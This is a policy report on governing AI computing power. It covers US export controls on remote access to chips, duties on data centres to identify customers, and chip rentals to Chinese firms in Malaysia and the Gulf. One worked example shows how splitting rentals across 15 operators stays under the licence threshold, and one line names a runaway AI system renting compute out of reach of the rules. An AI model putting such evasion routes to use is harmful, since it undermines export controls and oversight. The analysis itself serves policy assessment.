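12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | About 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| MI325X | 20,900 | About 570 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |

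An installation of 760 H100s is small by industry standards and would have cost about $26 million at the chip's release price. About 42 servers with eight B200s each would exceed the threshold. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach it.

The threshold applies to the computing power that the Chinese customers can use, not the size of the data centre. A data centre with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a company in Shanghai is below the threshold, while one with 1,000 that rents all of them to the same company is above it. TPP measures speed, so the length of the rental does not matter. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, even though it gets 36 times as many chip-hours (6.1 million) as one that exceeds the threshold by renting 1,000 for a week (168,000).

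The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers" so that operators can't easily avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud company that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites is providing 800, which is over the limit. The treatment of several Chinese customers at one site is less clear. The Bureau refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" in one passage and to "companies" in another, but the threshold is an aggregate, so a cautious operator would add the customers together.

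The control also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre later takes on enough Chinese customers to pass the threshold, whoever makes the change needs a licence at that point, even if they had no part in the original purchase. This is because US export law treats a new use of a controlled item within the same foreign country as an in-country transfer. The Bureau made the permitted use of a chip depend on who rents it, so it did not have to redefine cloud services as exports. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

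Sellers who know of a prohibited end use anywhere in the supply chain also cannot avoid US export law by building the chips into another product. Morrison Foerster notes that these sellers may not use the *de minimis* provisions, which usually exempt a foreign-made product if American content makes up only a small part of its value.

The licence requirement exempts one end use, commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The Bureau considers these systems less of a threat to national security. But they can run on the same chips that train large language models, so the exemption depends on how a customer uses the chips, not on any visible feature of the hardware.

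### What the seller knows

The end-use control applies only when the party exporting or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the end use. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller cannot avoid the control by deliberately not asking. A chip maker that sells 20,000 B200s to a new cloud company whose only announced customer is in Beijing could hardly claim to lack such knowledge.

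Suppose instead that the customer is a recently formed Norwegian company that pays on time and secretly passes its access on to a Chinese developer. The rule covers this indirect access, but an operator that made reasonable enquiries and found nothing suspicious did not have the knowledge that triggers the duty. The control is therefore likely to work better against well-known Chinese companies that rent openly than against customers who conceal who they are. The destination requirement avoids this weakness because a seller always has to know which country it is shipping to.

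### Three sales

In the first case, the need for a licence changes over time. An American cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore buys 5,000 B200s to serve local banks. The chips are covered items and Singapore is one of the five added countries, but the ultimate parent is American, so the exporter files a report and needs no licence. A year later the subsidiary agrees to rent 400 of the chips to Alibaba, whose headquarters are in China. At 36,000 TPP each, these chips total 14,400,000 TPP, which is over the threshold, so the subsidiary needs a licence before the rental begins. The exclusion for companies with an American parent does not apply here because it covers only the destination requirement. If the subsidiary rented out 300 chips instead, the total would be 10,800,000 TPP and it would not need a licence.

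For the second, take the Malaysian data centre in which ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s, with the same invented Emirati operator. Suppose the operator orders another 36,000 in December 2026. The order needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the operator is not American. The end use also requires a licence, because the new chips alone total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold, and ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing.

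ByteDance might reply that the chips will only recommend videos to TikTok users. If that were true, the exemption for recommender systems would remove the second ground but not the first, so the Bureau would still have to approve the sale. If the data centre were in Norway, only the second ground would apply, and the decision would depend on what ByteDance ran on the chips. The operator may not know, because it can see how many chips ByteDance is using but not necessarily whether they are recommending videos or training a language model.

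In the third case, an AI company in Shanghai rents 700 H100s from each of 15 operators in Norway, Japan and Canada. The company has no military customers and is not on the Entity List. The chips are covered items, but exporting them to these three countries required no licence, and each operator is a local company. Each operator provides 700 × 15,800 = 11,060,000 TPP, just below the threshold. The sites belong to unrelated companies and do not share work, so they do not appear to be linked data centres. Together they give the Shanghai company 10,500 H100s without anyone needing a licence.

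The company could not use them as a single cluster, because chips training one model must exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building. It could still use them to run finished models, generate training data, or carry out many smaller experiments. If the company wrote software to combine the sites, the Bureau might argue that it had linked them, though the definition seems to describe how the data centres operate rather than what a customer does with them. Either way, no single operator would know about the other 14. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare customer records across companies and countries, which § 744.24 does not provide for.

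### The share of computing power within reach

The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power. Export licences do not affect who rents chips there, although American authorities could act under other laws. In China, which has about 10%, licences can limit new deliveries of foreign chips, but they give American officials little control over chips that have already arrived and none over deliveries of chips that China makes without US technology.

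The remaining 18% is in other countries. If the aim is to slow China, § 744.24 applies in principle to all of it, since a covered chip in any third country may need a licence once a large Chinese customer uses it. Before November 2026, an operator in most of those countries could rent to such a customer without permission. But 18% is an upper limit on the rule's reach, because the rule doesn't cover customers below the threshold and will often fail in practice when customers conceal who they are.

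The result is different if the aim is to stop a criminal group or a runaway AI system. Neither needs to have any connection with a company in a Group D:5 country, and without one the new end-use control does not apply, however much computing power they rent. When a company applies for a licence to ship chips to Brazil, the Bureau can ask who the first buyer is, but renting those chips to a criminal group a year later would not normally require a new application. For these actors, licences mainly determine which companies own chips, and the owners choose their customers.

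### How settled the rules are

The November rule is an interim final rule, which means that it is already in force while the Bureau collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to address the threshold and the way it adds up linked sites. Either could change. The rule has an unusual origin, too: in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau states that it was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

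John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule as "an important step" in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But a new administration can undo its predecessor's regulations, as happened to the Diffusion Rule within four months, and a statute would last longer. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill also needs the Senate's approval. It would extend the main export-control statute to remote access, which could let the Bureau regulate foreign customers of data centres inside the United States. A rule about exporting chips cannot reach those customers.

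The Senate's 2025 version of the annual defence bill would have made chip makers offer their products to American buyers before selling to China, but the final bill left this out. No chip provision in the following year's bill had become law by early December 2026.

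## Customer checks and reporting duties on data centres

To learn who those customers are, a government can put duties on the provider that rents out the chips or on the customer that rents them. An identity duty requires the provider to establish who the customer is. In its fullest form, as Ansari describes it, the provider must also find out who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for. A reporting duty requires someone to tell the government about large-scale computing. The holder of a big cluster may have to report the cluster's location and power, or a developer may have to report that it is training a very large model.

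A government usually needs both customer checks and reporting duties. Identity records can name a tenant without showing whether it rents five chips or 5,000, and a report of 100,000 chips in Ohio does not identify the 300 companies using them. Coverage also requires the power to cut a tenant off, which neither duty provides.

Landlords' billing systems already record much of what a tenant does, including its power draw and network traffic. According to Ansari, software trained on such signals has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against tenants who disguise their work. A tenant that one landlord turns away can also split its work among several other landlords.

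### The American proposal on customer identity

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules for American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), computing power rented over a network. The law firm Blank Rome describes three parts. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The department would be able to bar particular foreign persons, or customers in particular countries, from American services. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

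Under the proposal, a provider would have to report a training run if it had "knowledge" of it. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the word had much the same broad meaning as in export law. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the very broad definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) covered proxy services and the networks that store copies of websites close to their readers, few of which have much to do with AI chips. But the proposal was aimed at foreign customers, so a domestic criminal group would largely have escaped it.

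The proposal has never become law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Important federal rules normally go through White House review before publication, and the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* show 187 items awaiting review, with entries up to 4 December 2026. The only item from the Bureau of Industry and Security concerns equipment for separating lithium isotopes. A final rule on customer identity therefore does not look imminent, although the department may not have formally withdrawn the proposal.

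Part of the proposal's legal basis survives. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to Executive Order 13984, a 2021 order on cyberattacks, and to parts of Executive Order 14110. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the instruction to collect reports on training runs but left the 2021 order in place, so an administration could probably revive the identity checks without Congress. Executive Order 14110 only told the department to propose the checks, and no American provider has ever had to comply with them, although Ansari writes that the order "imposed" them.

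The US government has applied many of the abandoned Diffusion Rule's customer identity requirements through bilateral agreements and individual cases, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The most detailed public example is the January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to describe the Chinese buyer's identity checks and physical security. If the buyer rents the chips out, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application. On paper, an operator in China that rents out licensed H200s therefore has to account for its customers in more detail than one in the United States. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds an indirect check, since a seller or operator has to know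 whether a data centre's large customers are Chinese.

Congress may go further with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). If the bill became law, the Bureau would still have to write the rules. The Senate's version covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The think tank IAPS warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a company could avoid this version by training on a managed service, where the provider runs the software as well as the machines. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could rent 670,000 H100-equivalents abroad, which would raise their access to advanced computing power by about 60%.

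### The American proposal on large clusters

In September 2024 the Bureau proposed that American companies report large clusters and large training runs every quarter. According to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), each report would cover that quarter's activity and plans for the next six months. Companies would have 30 days to answer the Bureau's follow-up questions. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had sent seven reports of no change.

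Executive Order 14110 set the cluster threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with fast networking. In H100s, at their 16-bit speed, the threshold is

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000.

At 8-bit speed, the reporting threshold is about 51,000 of these chips. Few companies had clusters of either size in 2024. The reports would have shown where the largest sites were, but a tenant with 5,000 chips could have trained a model in a building that nobody had to report.

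This proposal is also absent from the White House list, and the order behind it is no longer in force. The Bureau carried out a mandatory survey in January 2024, and major developers and computing providers responded, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. That survey is now almost three years old, and the world's stock of AI chips has probably grown more than tenfold since. The Bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. The Act is still in force, so a new survey would need only a decision to run one.

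### Laws that bind developers

The AI laws that have taken effect in Europe and America place their duties on model developers. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and document how much computation it used. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

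California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report such incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

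None of these laws requires a data-centre operator to ask what a customer is training. In 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a very large model, and to keep the ability to shut them down. That would have met both conditions of coverage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left the duty out. The remaining rules work well for companies like OpenAI or Google, which announce their models and have revenue to lose. But an unauthorised actor has no reason to publish a safety framework, and data-centre operators have no duty to check whether their customers have published one.

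### Permits for moving chips onward

Some governments also control chip exports. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needs a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010. It relied on the Act's catch-all clause, which covers items that are not on the control list. A trader who knows or reasonably suspects that such an item will be misused must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it.

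Malaysia's permit requirement fills a gap in the US rules because Malaysian officials can open crates at Malaysian ports, which American officials cannot do on their own authority. But a smuggler who mislabels a crate will not apply for a permit. The requirement also does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and serve customers elsewhere, such as the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance plans to use there.

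### Twelve jurisdictions compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "US licence" means that a local buyer with no American or Chinese parent company generally needs a US licence to receive covered chips. "General law" means ordinary export controls on goods with military uses, which may or may not apply to a particular chip.

| Jurisdiction | US licence to bring chips in | Permit to send chips onward | Landlord must identify customers | Large clusters reported | Developers report |
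|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not applicable | US export licence | Proposed in 2024, not in force | Proposed in 2024, not in force | State laws only |
| European Union | No | General law | No | Energy data only | Yes, above 10²⁵ operations |
| United Kingdom | No | General law | No | No | Voluntary |
| Japan | No | General law | No | No | Duty to cooperate, no penalties |
| South Korea | No | General law | No | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
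| Singapore | Yes | General law | No | No | Voluntary |
| Malaysia | Yes | AI chip permit | No | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | General law | If a US licence requires it | If a US licence requires it | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | General law | If a US licence requires it | If a US licence requires it | No |
| India | No | General law | Yes | No | Voluntary |
| Brazil | Yes | General law | No | No | No |
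| China | Yes | General law | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for public services |

A "no" is harder to confirm than a "yes", because a duty may be in a telecoms or energy law that doesn't mention AI. A "no" is therefore best read as "no general duty known", and an assessor who relies on one should check it with a local lawyer. Brazil and Malaysia have both been preparing general AI laws, so their entries in the last column may soon be out of date.

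Only India and China place a clear, general duty on data centre landlords to identify their customers. India's duty comes from directions that its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued in April 2022, before AI chips were much of a political issue. China's comes from rules requiring real names for online services, including cloud services. The United States, with about 72% of the world's AI computing power, has no such duty. If the purpose of compute governance is to slow China, records held by Chinese landlords do not count towards coverage, which leaves only India.

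The January 2024 proposal would have changed this considerably if it had taken effect, because it applied to American providers and their resellers. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records and enforce rules for governments, which would extend American checks to the many foreign data centres that American companies run. But identity checks can only apply to chips that someone rents out, which are less than half of the world's total, so reporting duties matter more for the rest.

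### One tenant in four countries

Take an invented company, registered in Switzerland, whose real owners hide behind nominees. It wants 5,000 H100s for 100 days to train a model for its own use. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a plausible rate for training, the computation comes to

5,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the European threshold and about a sixth of the Californian one. The company has no Chinese parent, but if it had one, its 79 million TPP would be more than six times the limit in the November rule.

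In Virginia, the landlord would keep an invoice and a log of chip-hours for its own purposes. US sanctions law bars it from dealing with people on the government's lists, so it has a reason to check the tenant's name and owners. But no general rule specifies how to verify them or requires the landlord to file a report. The tenant would have nothing to report under the state laws, since it would need about 585 days on these chips to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

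In Germany, the data centre would have to report under EU energy rules, which apply to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, or roughly 400 H100s. Each year the operator reports its name, location, and power and energy use, but does not name its tenants. The tenant would have to notify the Commission under the AI Act if it meant to offer the model in the EU, but it is training only for its own use elsewhere, so it would probably fall outside the Act.

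Malaysia's July 2025 permit requirement applies to chips leaving the country, so it does not cover chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre. If the data centre's operator bought the chips after 19 November 2026, it may have needed a US licence with conditions about customers. If it bought them a year earlier, it probably did not need one, and in that case nobody would have to record anything about the customer renting the chips.

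In India, the landlord must record the tenant's validated name, address and contact details, its ownership, its stated purpose, the dates of hire and the network addresses it used. It must keep these records for five years after the contract ends. The landlord would therefore have to ask for these details, though the nominees might still deceive it. But it only has to hand over the records when the authorities request them, and the directions do not require a count of the chips, so an official would need some other reason to suspect this tenant among thousands.

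Providers and customers can also avoid India's rule by moving. ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark, which sell private internet connections, removed their Indian servers in 2022 rather than keep the records it required. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian IP addresses from machines in Singapore and Britain. A data centre full of H100s is much harder to move than a few servers, but a tenant that dislikes India's rules can rent in Malaysia instead.

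### Duties on the books and duties enforced

A legal duty may take effect long before anyone enforces it. The EU's duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

In the United States, the Bureau's May 2026 guidance upheld the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Under the same guidance, however, "bona fide operators" of data centres need not stop using chips covered by the requirement "until further notice" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The guidance did not define a bona fide operator or give a date. An assessor who read only the licence requirement would have concluded that those chips were under control, although they were running as before. The November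 rule's deadline for existing data centres falls in mid-February 2027.

A duty may produce unreliable records even when companies obey it. Ansari finds that the EU, the UK and the United States under Executive Order 14110 all relied on computation figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check these figures or find a training run that a developer left out.

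An assessor can allow for this by discounting in steps. Suppose a country has 100,000 rentable H100s and a law requiring landlords to identify their customers. Landlords with 90,000 of the chips keep the records, an audit finds the true owner named for 70% of those chips, and officials can obtain the records within a week for 80% of the chips correctly identified. The number of chips whose users the authorities could identify in time is

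100,000 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 50,000,

or half of what the statute suggests. The audit figure is usually the one missing. Where no regulator has published an inspection or imposed a fine, a wide range for that step is more honest than a single number.

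## Large data centres in lightly regulated countries

Some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States and China are in countries that impose few requirements on the people who run or rent them. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Brazil have no general law requiring data centre landlords to identify their tenants. India has one, but officials see the records only if they ask. A foreign government can often give orders to the company that runs a site or supplies its chips, even in places sometimes called unregulated jurisdictions. An assessor therefore needs to know who owns, runs and rents each site, and which outside government could compel one of them to act.

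### Why companies build there

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years. Speed matters most in the model, where a year's delay would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost it $441 million. Cheap land and labour make little difference because most of the expense is computing equipment, which costs much the same everywhere.

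The United Arab Emirates came first in the ranking. A project there takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. India came fifth, but it would rank second if its projects were built a year faster. Colt took six years to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai after buying the land. These estimates leave out the recent war between the United States and Iran. In the model, a short war puts the Emirates slightly behind the United States, and a long one drops them to sixth.

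The model does not cover Malaysia, where the southern state of Johor has become the main data-centre hub. Johor lies across a strait from Singapore, which paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022 and has rationed them since. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026) attributes part of Johor's growth to spillover from Singapore, and *Malaysia's Data Center Boom* also cites natural resources and a government that welcomes investors. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

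None of these reasons has much to do with rules on AI, and American companies would probably have built in Johor and Abu Dhabi anyway. The rules matter a great deal to Chinese customers, because they could rent chips in Malaysia that they could not import into China. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a former manager of a Malaysian project who said that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity in advance and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. The manager also expected that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never open because of the November 2026 rule. This is a single anonymous estimate, but it suggests how much of the planned building depended on Chinese demand.

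### Eight countries compared

Complete figures for AI computing power do not exist for any of the eight countries. The table lists the best-known sites and plans. Several were announced by companies in 2025 and may have changed since.

| Country | Capacity running or planned | Owners and operators | Known or intended users | Main outside hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 117 data centres of all kinds, with a maximum demand of about 23,500 MW | YTL, DayOne, Aolani Cloud, Microsoft, Alibaba Cloud | ByteDance, Alibaba, American cloud customers | US licences and blacklist |
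| Singapore | About 1,400 MW of all kinds in 2024; at least 300 MW more planned | American, Chinese and local companies | Regional businesses | US licences; American operators |
| Indonesia | One project of 625 AI systems; about 2,300 Blackwell chips at another site | Megaspeed, Indosat | Alibaba's Singapore unit; INF Tech of Shanghai | US licences |
| Thailand | 85 racks of Blackwell chips planned for Bangkok in 2025 | Megaspeed's Thai unit; American cloud companies elsewhere | Not disclosed for the 85 racks | US licences |
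| United Arab Emirates | 1,000 MW planned for Stargate UAE, on a 5,000 MW campus | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | OpenAI | US licence conditions; American operators |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain plans 1,900 MW by 2030 | Humain; American and Chinese cloud companies | SpaceXAI, which agreed in 2025 to a 500 MW site | US licence conditions |
| India | Google plans about 1,000 MW at Visakhapatnam; a subsidised national pool had 38,000 chips in 2025 | Google, Reliance, smaller Indian companies | Google; Indian start-ups and researchers | American operators |
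| Brazil | About 300 MW planned at Pecém, opening in 2027 | Omnia, a Brazilian company | TikTok | US licences |

The Malaysian figure of 23,500 megawatts comes from the country's trade minister, whom Mustaffa quotes. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power almost 12 million chips. If they were all B200s, they would be equivalent to more than 25 million H100s, about half of the world's stock measured in H100-equivalents. All the countries outside the United States and China together have only about 18% of that stock. Most of the Malaysian figure must therefore be capacity that sites may draw in future or power for ordinary computing.

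Counting the data centres with Chinese involvement is more useful for judging who might be using the chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, cites a *New York Times* finding that companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers built at least 29 of the 85 large data centres (34%) in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This figure doesn't measure the share of chips involved, and a site counts even if its Chinese customer rents only one floor.

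India and Brazil differ from the other countries in who controls the data centres. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of Indian projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so the US government may have no company there to instruct. Brazil's largest project has a Brazilian owner and a Chinese-controlled tenant. American officials gained a general power to license chips going there only in November 2026.

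### How Chinese companies came to rent American chips abroad

US export rules did not treat renting out chips as an export, so a company in a third country could buy advanced chips, keep them there and sell a Chinese developer access to hardware it could not import. The company gained a customer willing to sign a contract for several years.

The best-known case is ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, which came to light in March 2026. Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company, owns and operates it. Tom's Hardware describes 500 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, supplied by the server builder Aivres. ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development outside China. The Decoder reports that ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia.

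It is unclear how much of this cluster exists. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani's spokesman said the company was operating about $100 million worth at the time, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. At the planned price of roughly $69,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 1,400 B200s, or 4% of the planned 36,000. Counting all 36,000 as running in March 2026 would have overstated the cluster's operating size about 25-fold.

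Alibaba's arrangements were probably larger. Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips and that the United States blacklisted in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. According to the main entries, listed in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, agreed in March 2025 to refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 Blackwell computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, under a contract running to March 2028.

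Both deposits work out at about $3.45 million per unit, close to the price of a full rack of 72 chips. If the entries describe racks and the smaller entry is a revision of the larger, Alibaba had arranged to use roughly 32,000 to 44,000 Blackwell chips. If the smaller entry is an addition to the larger, the total is about 76,000 chips, or 170,000 H100-equivalents.

Other entries fit together well enough to show which purchases were probably meant for Alibaba. A later agreement with Apex, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of computing power, due by the end of February 2026. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had ordered 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300 chips from Aivres. A 72-chip GB300 rack performs about 180 petaflops at 16 bits, and

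249 × 180 = 44,820.

The numbers match exactly, so the modules were almost certainly racks, and Speedmatrix very likely bought them to fulfil the agreement with Alibaba. Similarly, another agreement with Apex covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips.

The largest Speedmatrix orders come to about 6,500 servers with H100s or H200s, plus the 249 racks. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers hold about 52,000 chips, and the racks add 45,000 H100-equivalents. The total of 97,000 is about a seventh of the 670,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies could rent abroad, according to reports IAPS cites. But Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed received or who used all of the equipment. The amounts also overlap, because the records mix deposits, amendments and loans with completed deals.

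There is separate evidence that some of the chips were running. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. The Megaspeed records include a seven-year agreement with a YTL company for 96 megawatts, enough for around 48,000 modern chips. YTL Power denied helping China obtain the chips and said that it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). The denial and the newspaper's account could both be true, because a landlord that leases out a building and its electricity can obey the law without choosing who uses the machines inside.

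Indonesia had a smaller case of the same kind in 2025, when the telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Aivres for a site in Jakarta, to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Aivres is based in California but has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist, as The Straits Times notes. Chinese interests may therefore have been involved in supplying the chips as well as using them.

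### Which of the deals were lawful

Whether a US licence was needed depended mainly on who owned the chips. A company with no Chinese parent generally didn't need one if it bought chips for Malaysia or Indonesia before 19 November 2026 and then rented them to a Chinese customer. Nvidia therefore called ByteDance's plan legal, provided that Aolani built the cluster in line with export rules. However, in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a licence might be needed if a seller knew that the renter would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

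The Bureau maintains that chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence since November 2023. But after it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some sellers seem to have concluded that this earlier requirement had lapsed too. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold to such subsidiaries without licences in about a year (Tolomia 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). Nvidia said that the Bureau had told it of the requirement by letter. If Nvidia complied, most of the chips presumably reached the subsidiaries through server makers or dealers.

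The November 2026 rule has made the older rentals harder to classify, because the Bureau used it to make what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Those assertions could matter in an enforcement case, but they do not change what the Bureau had told companies when they signed. An assessor can reasonably record plain rentals from before the rule as lawful and purchases by Chinese subsidiaries as probably unlawful. Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed cannot yet be put in either group, because Reuters could not determine whether the chips needed licences or whether Megaspeed had obtained them.

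A deal that was lawful when it was made may not be allowed to continue. Aolani needs a licence by mid-February 2027 to keep serving ByteDance above the threshold, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. The Bureau says a data centre operator that ignores the deadline would "face future export restrictions". This will worry a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next chips more than one that has already bought all it needs.

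### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

Exporters have needed US approval for large chip shipments to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023, and the United States has used this power to demand much more than it does elsewhere. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The US and Emirati governments backed the deal with an assurance agreement on security.

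In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5,000-megawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. Under that split, American companies would run most of the computing power, and the US government could give them orders directly.

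The actual approvals were smaller. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 81,900 A100s, or about 26,000 H100s, to the Emirates. That month the Commerce Department also authorised up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for each of G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

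At two kilowatts per chip, 35,000 GB300s need about 70 megawatts, or 7% of the power capacity OpenAI and G42 plan for Stargate UAE. The companies would need many more approvals to fill the site. Approving chips in batches lets American officials check how the buyer used the last batch before they approve the next, and it gives the buyer a reason to keep its promises. Officials have less leverage as the site fills up, because the buyer needs fewer further approvals.

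There is little evidence of compliance. US law keeps export licence files confidential, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies and governments choose to announce. G42 and Humain have both promised to keep American chips away from Chinese companies, and Humain's chief executive has said it will not buy Huawei equipment. But Saudi Arabia is one of only five countries in Richardson and colleagues' dataset with both American and Chinese data-centre operators, so an inspector there would have to check that customers of one do not gain access to the other's chips. Until someone publishes an inspection, it seems right to count these sites as legally covered for the purpose of slowing China, but to assume that the rules may work much less well in practice.

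### Data embassies, satellites and ships

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host state agrees to treat the data and equipment as subject to another state's legal system. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2017. Luxembourg's police need Estonia's consent to search it, much as they would to enter an ordinary embassy. It stores backups of government records and does not house AI chips.

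Some Gulf states want to offer similar arrangements to businesses. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets data kept in Bahraini data centres by residents of a foreign state fall under that state's law. Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would cover foreign governments' own data centres as well as commercial ones whose customers choose a foreign law.

The effect on coverage would depend on the two countries' laws. If an American company ran 50,000 H100s in Saudi Arabia under US law, the US government would gain a clearer right to demand customer records. Those records might contain little, though, because the US has no general rule requiring American companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. If the country whose law applied had weaker rules than the host, the arrangement could reduce coverage, because the host would have given up its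 right to enter the data centre. In either case, the chips would still need a US export licence, and the host would still control the electricity.

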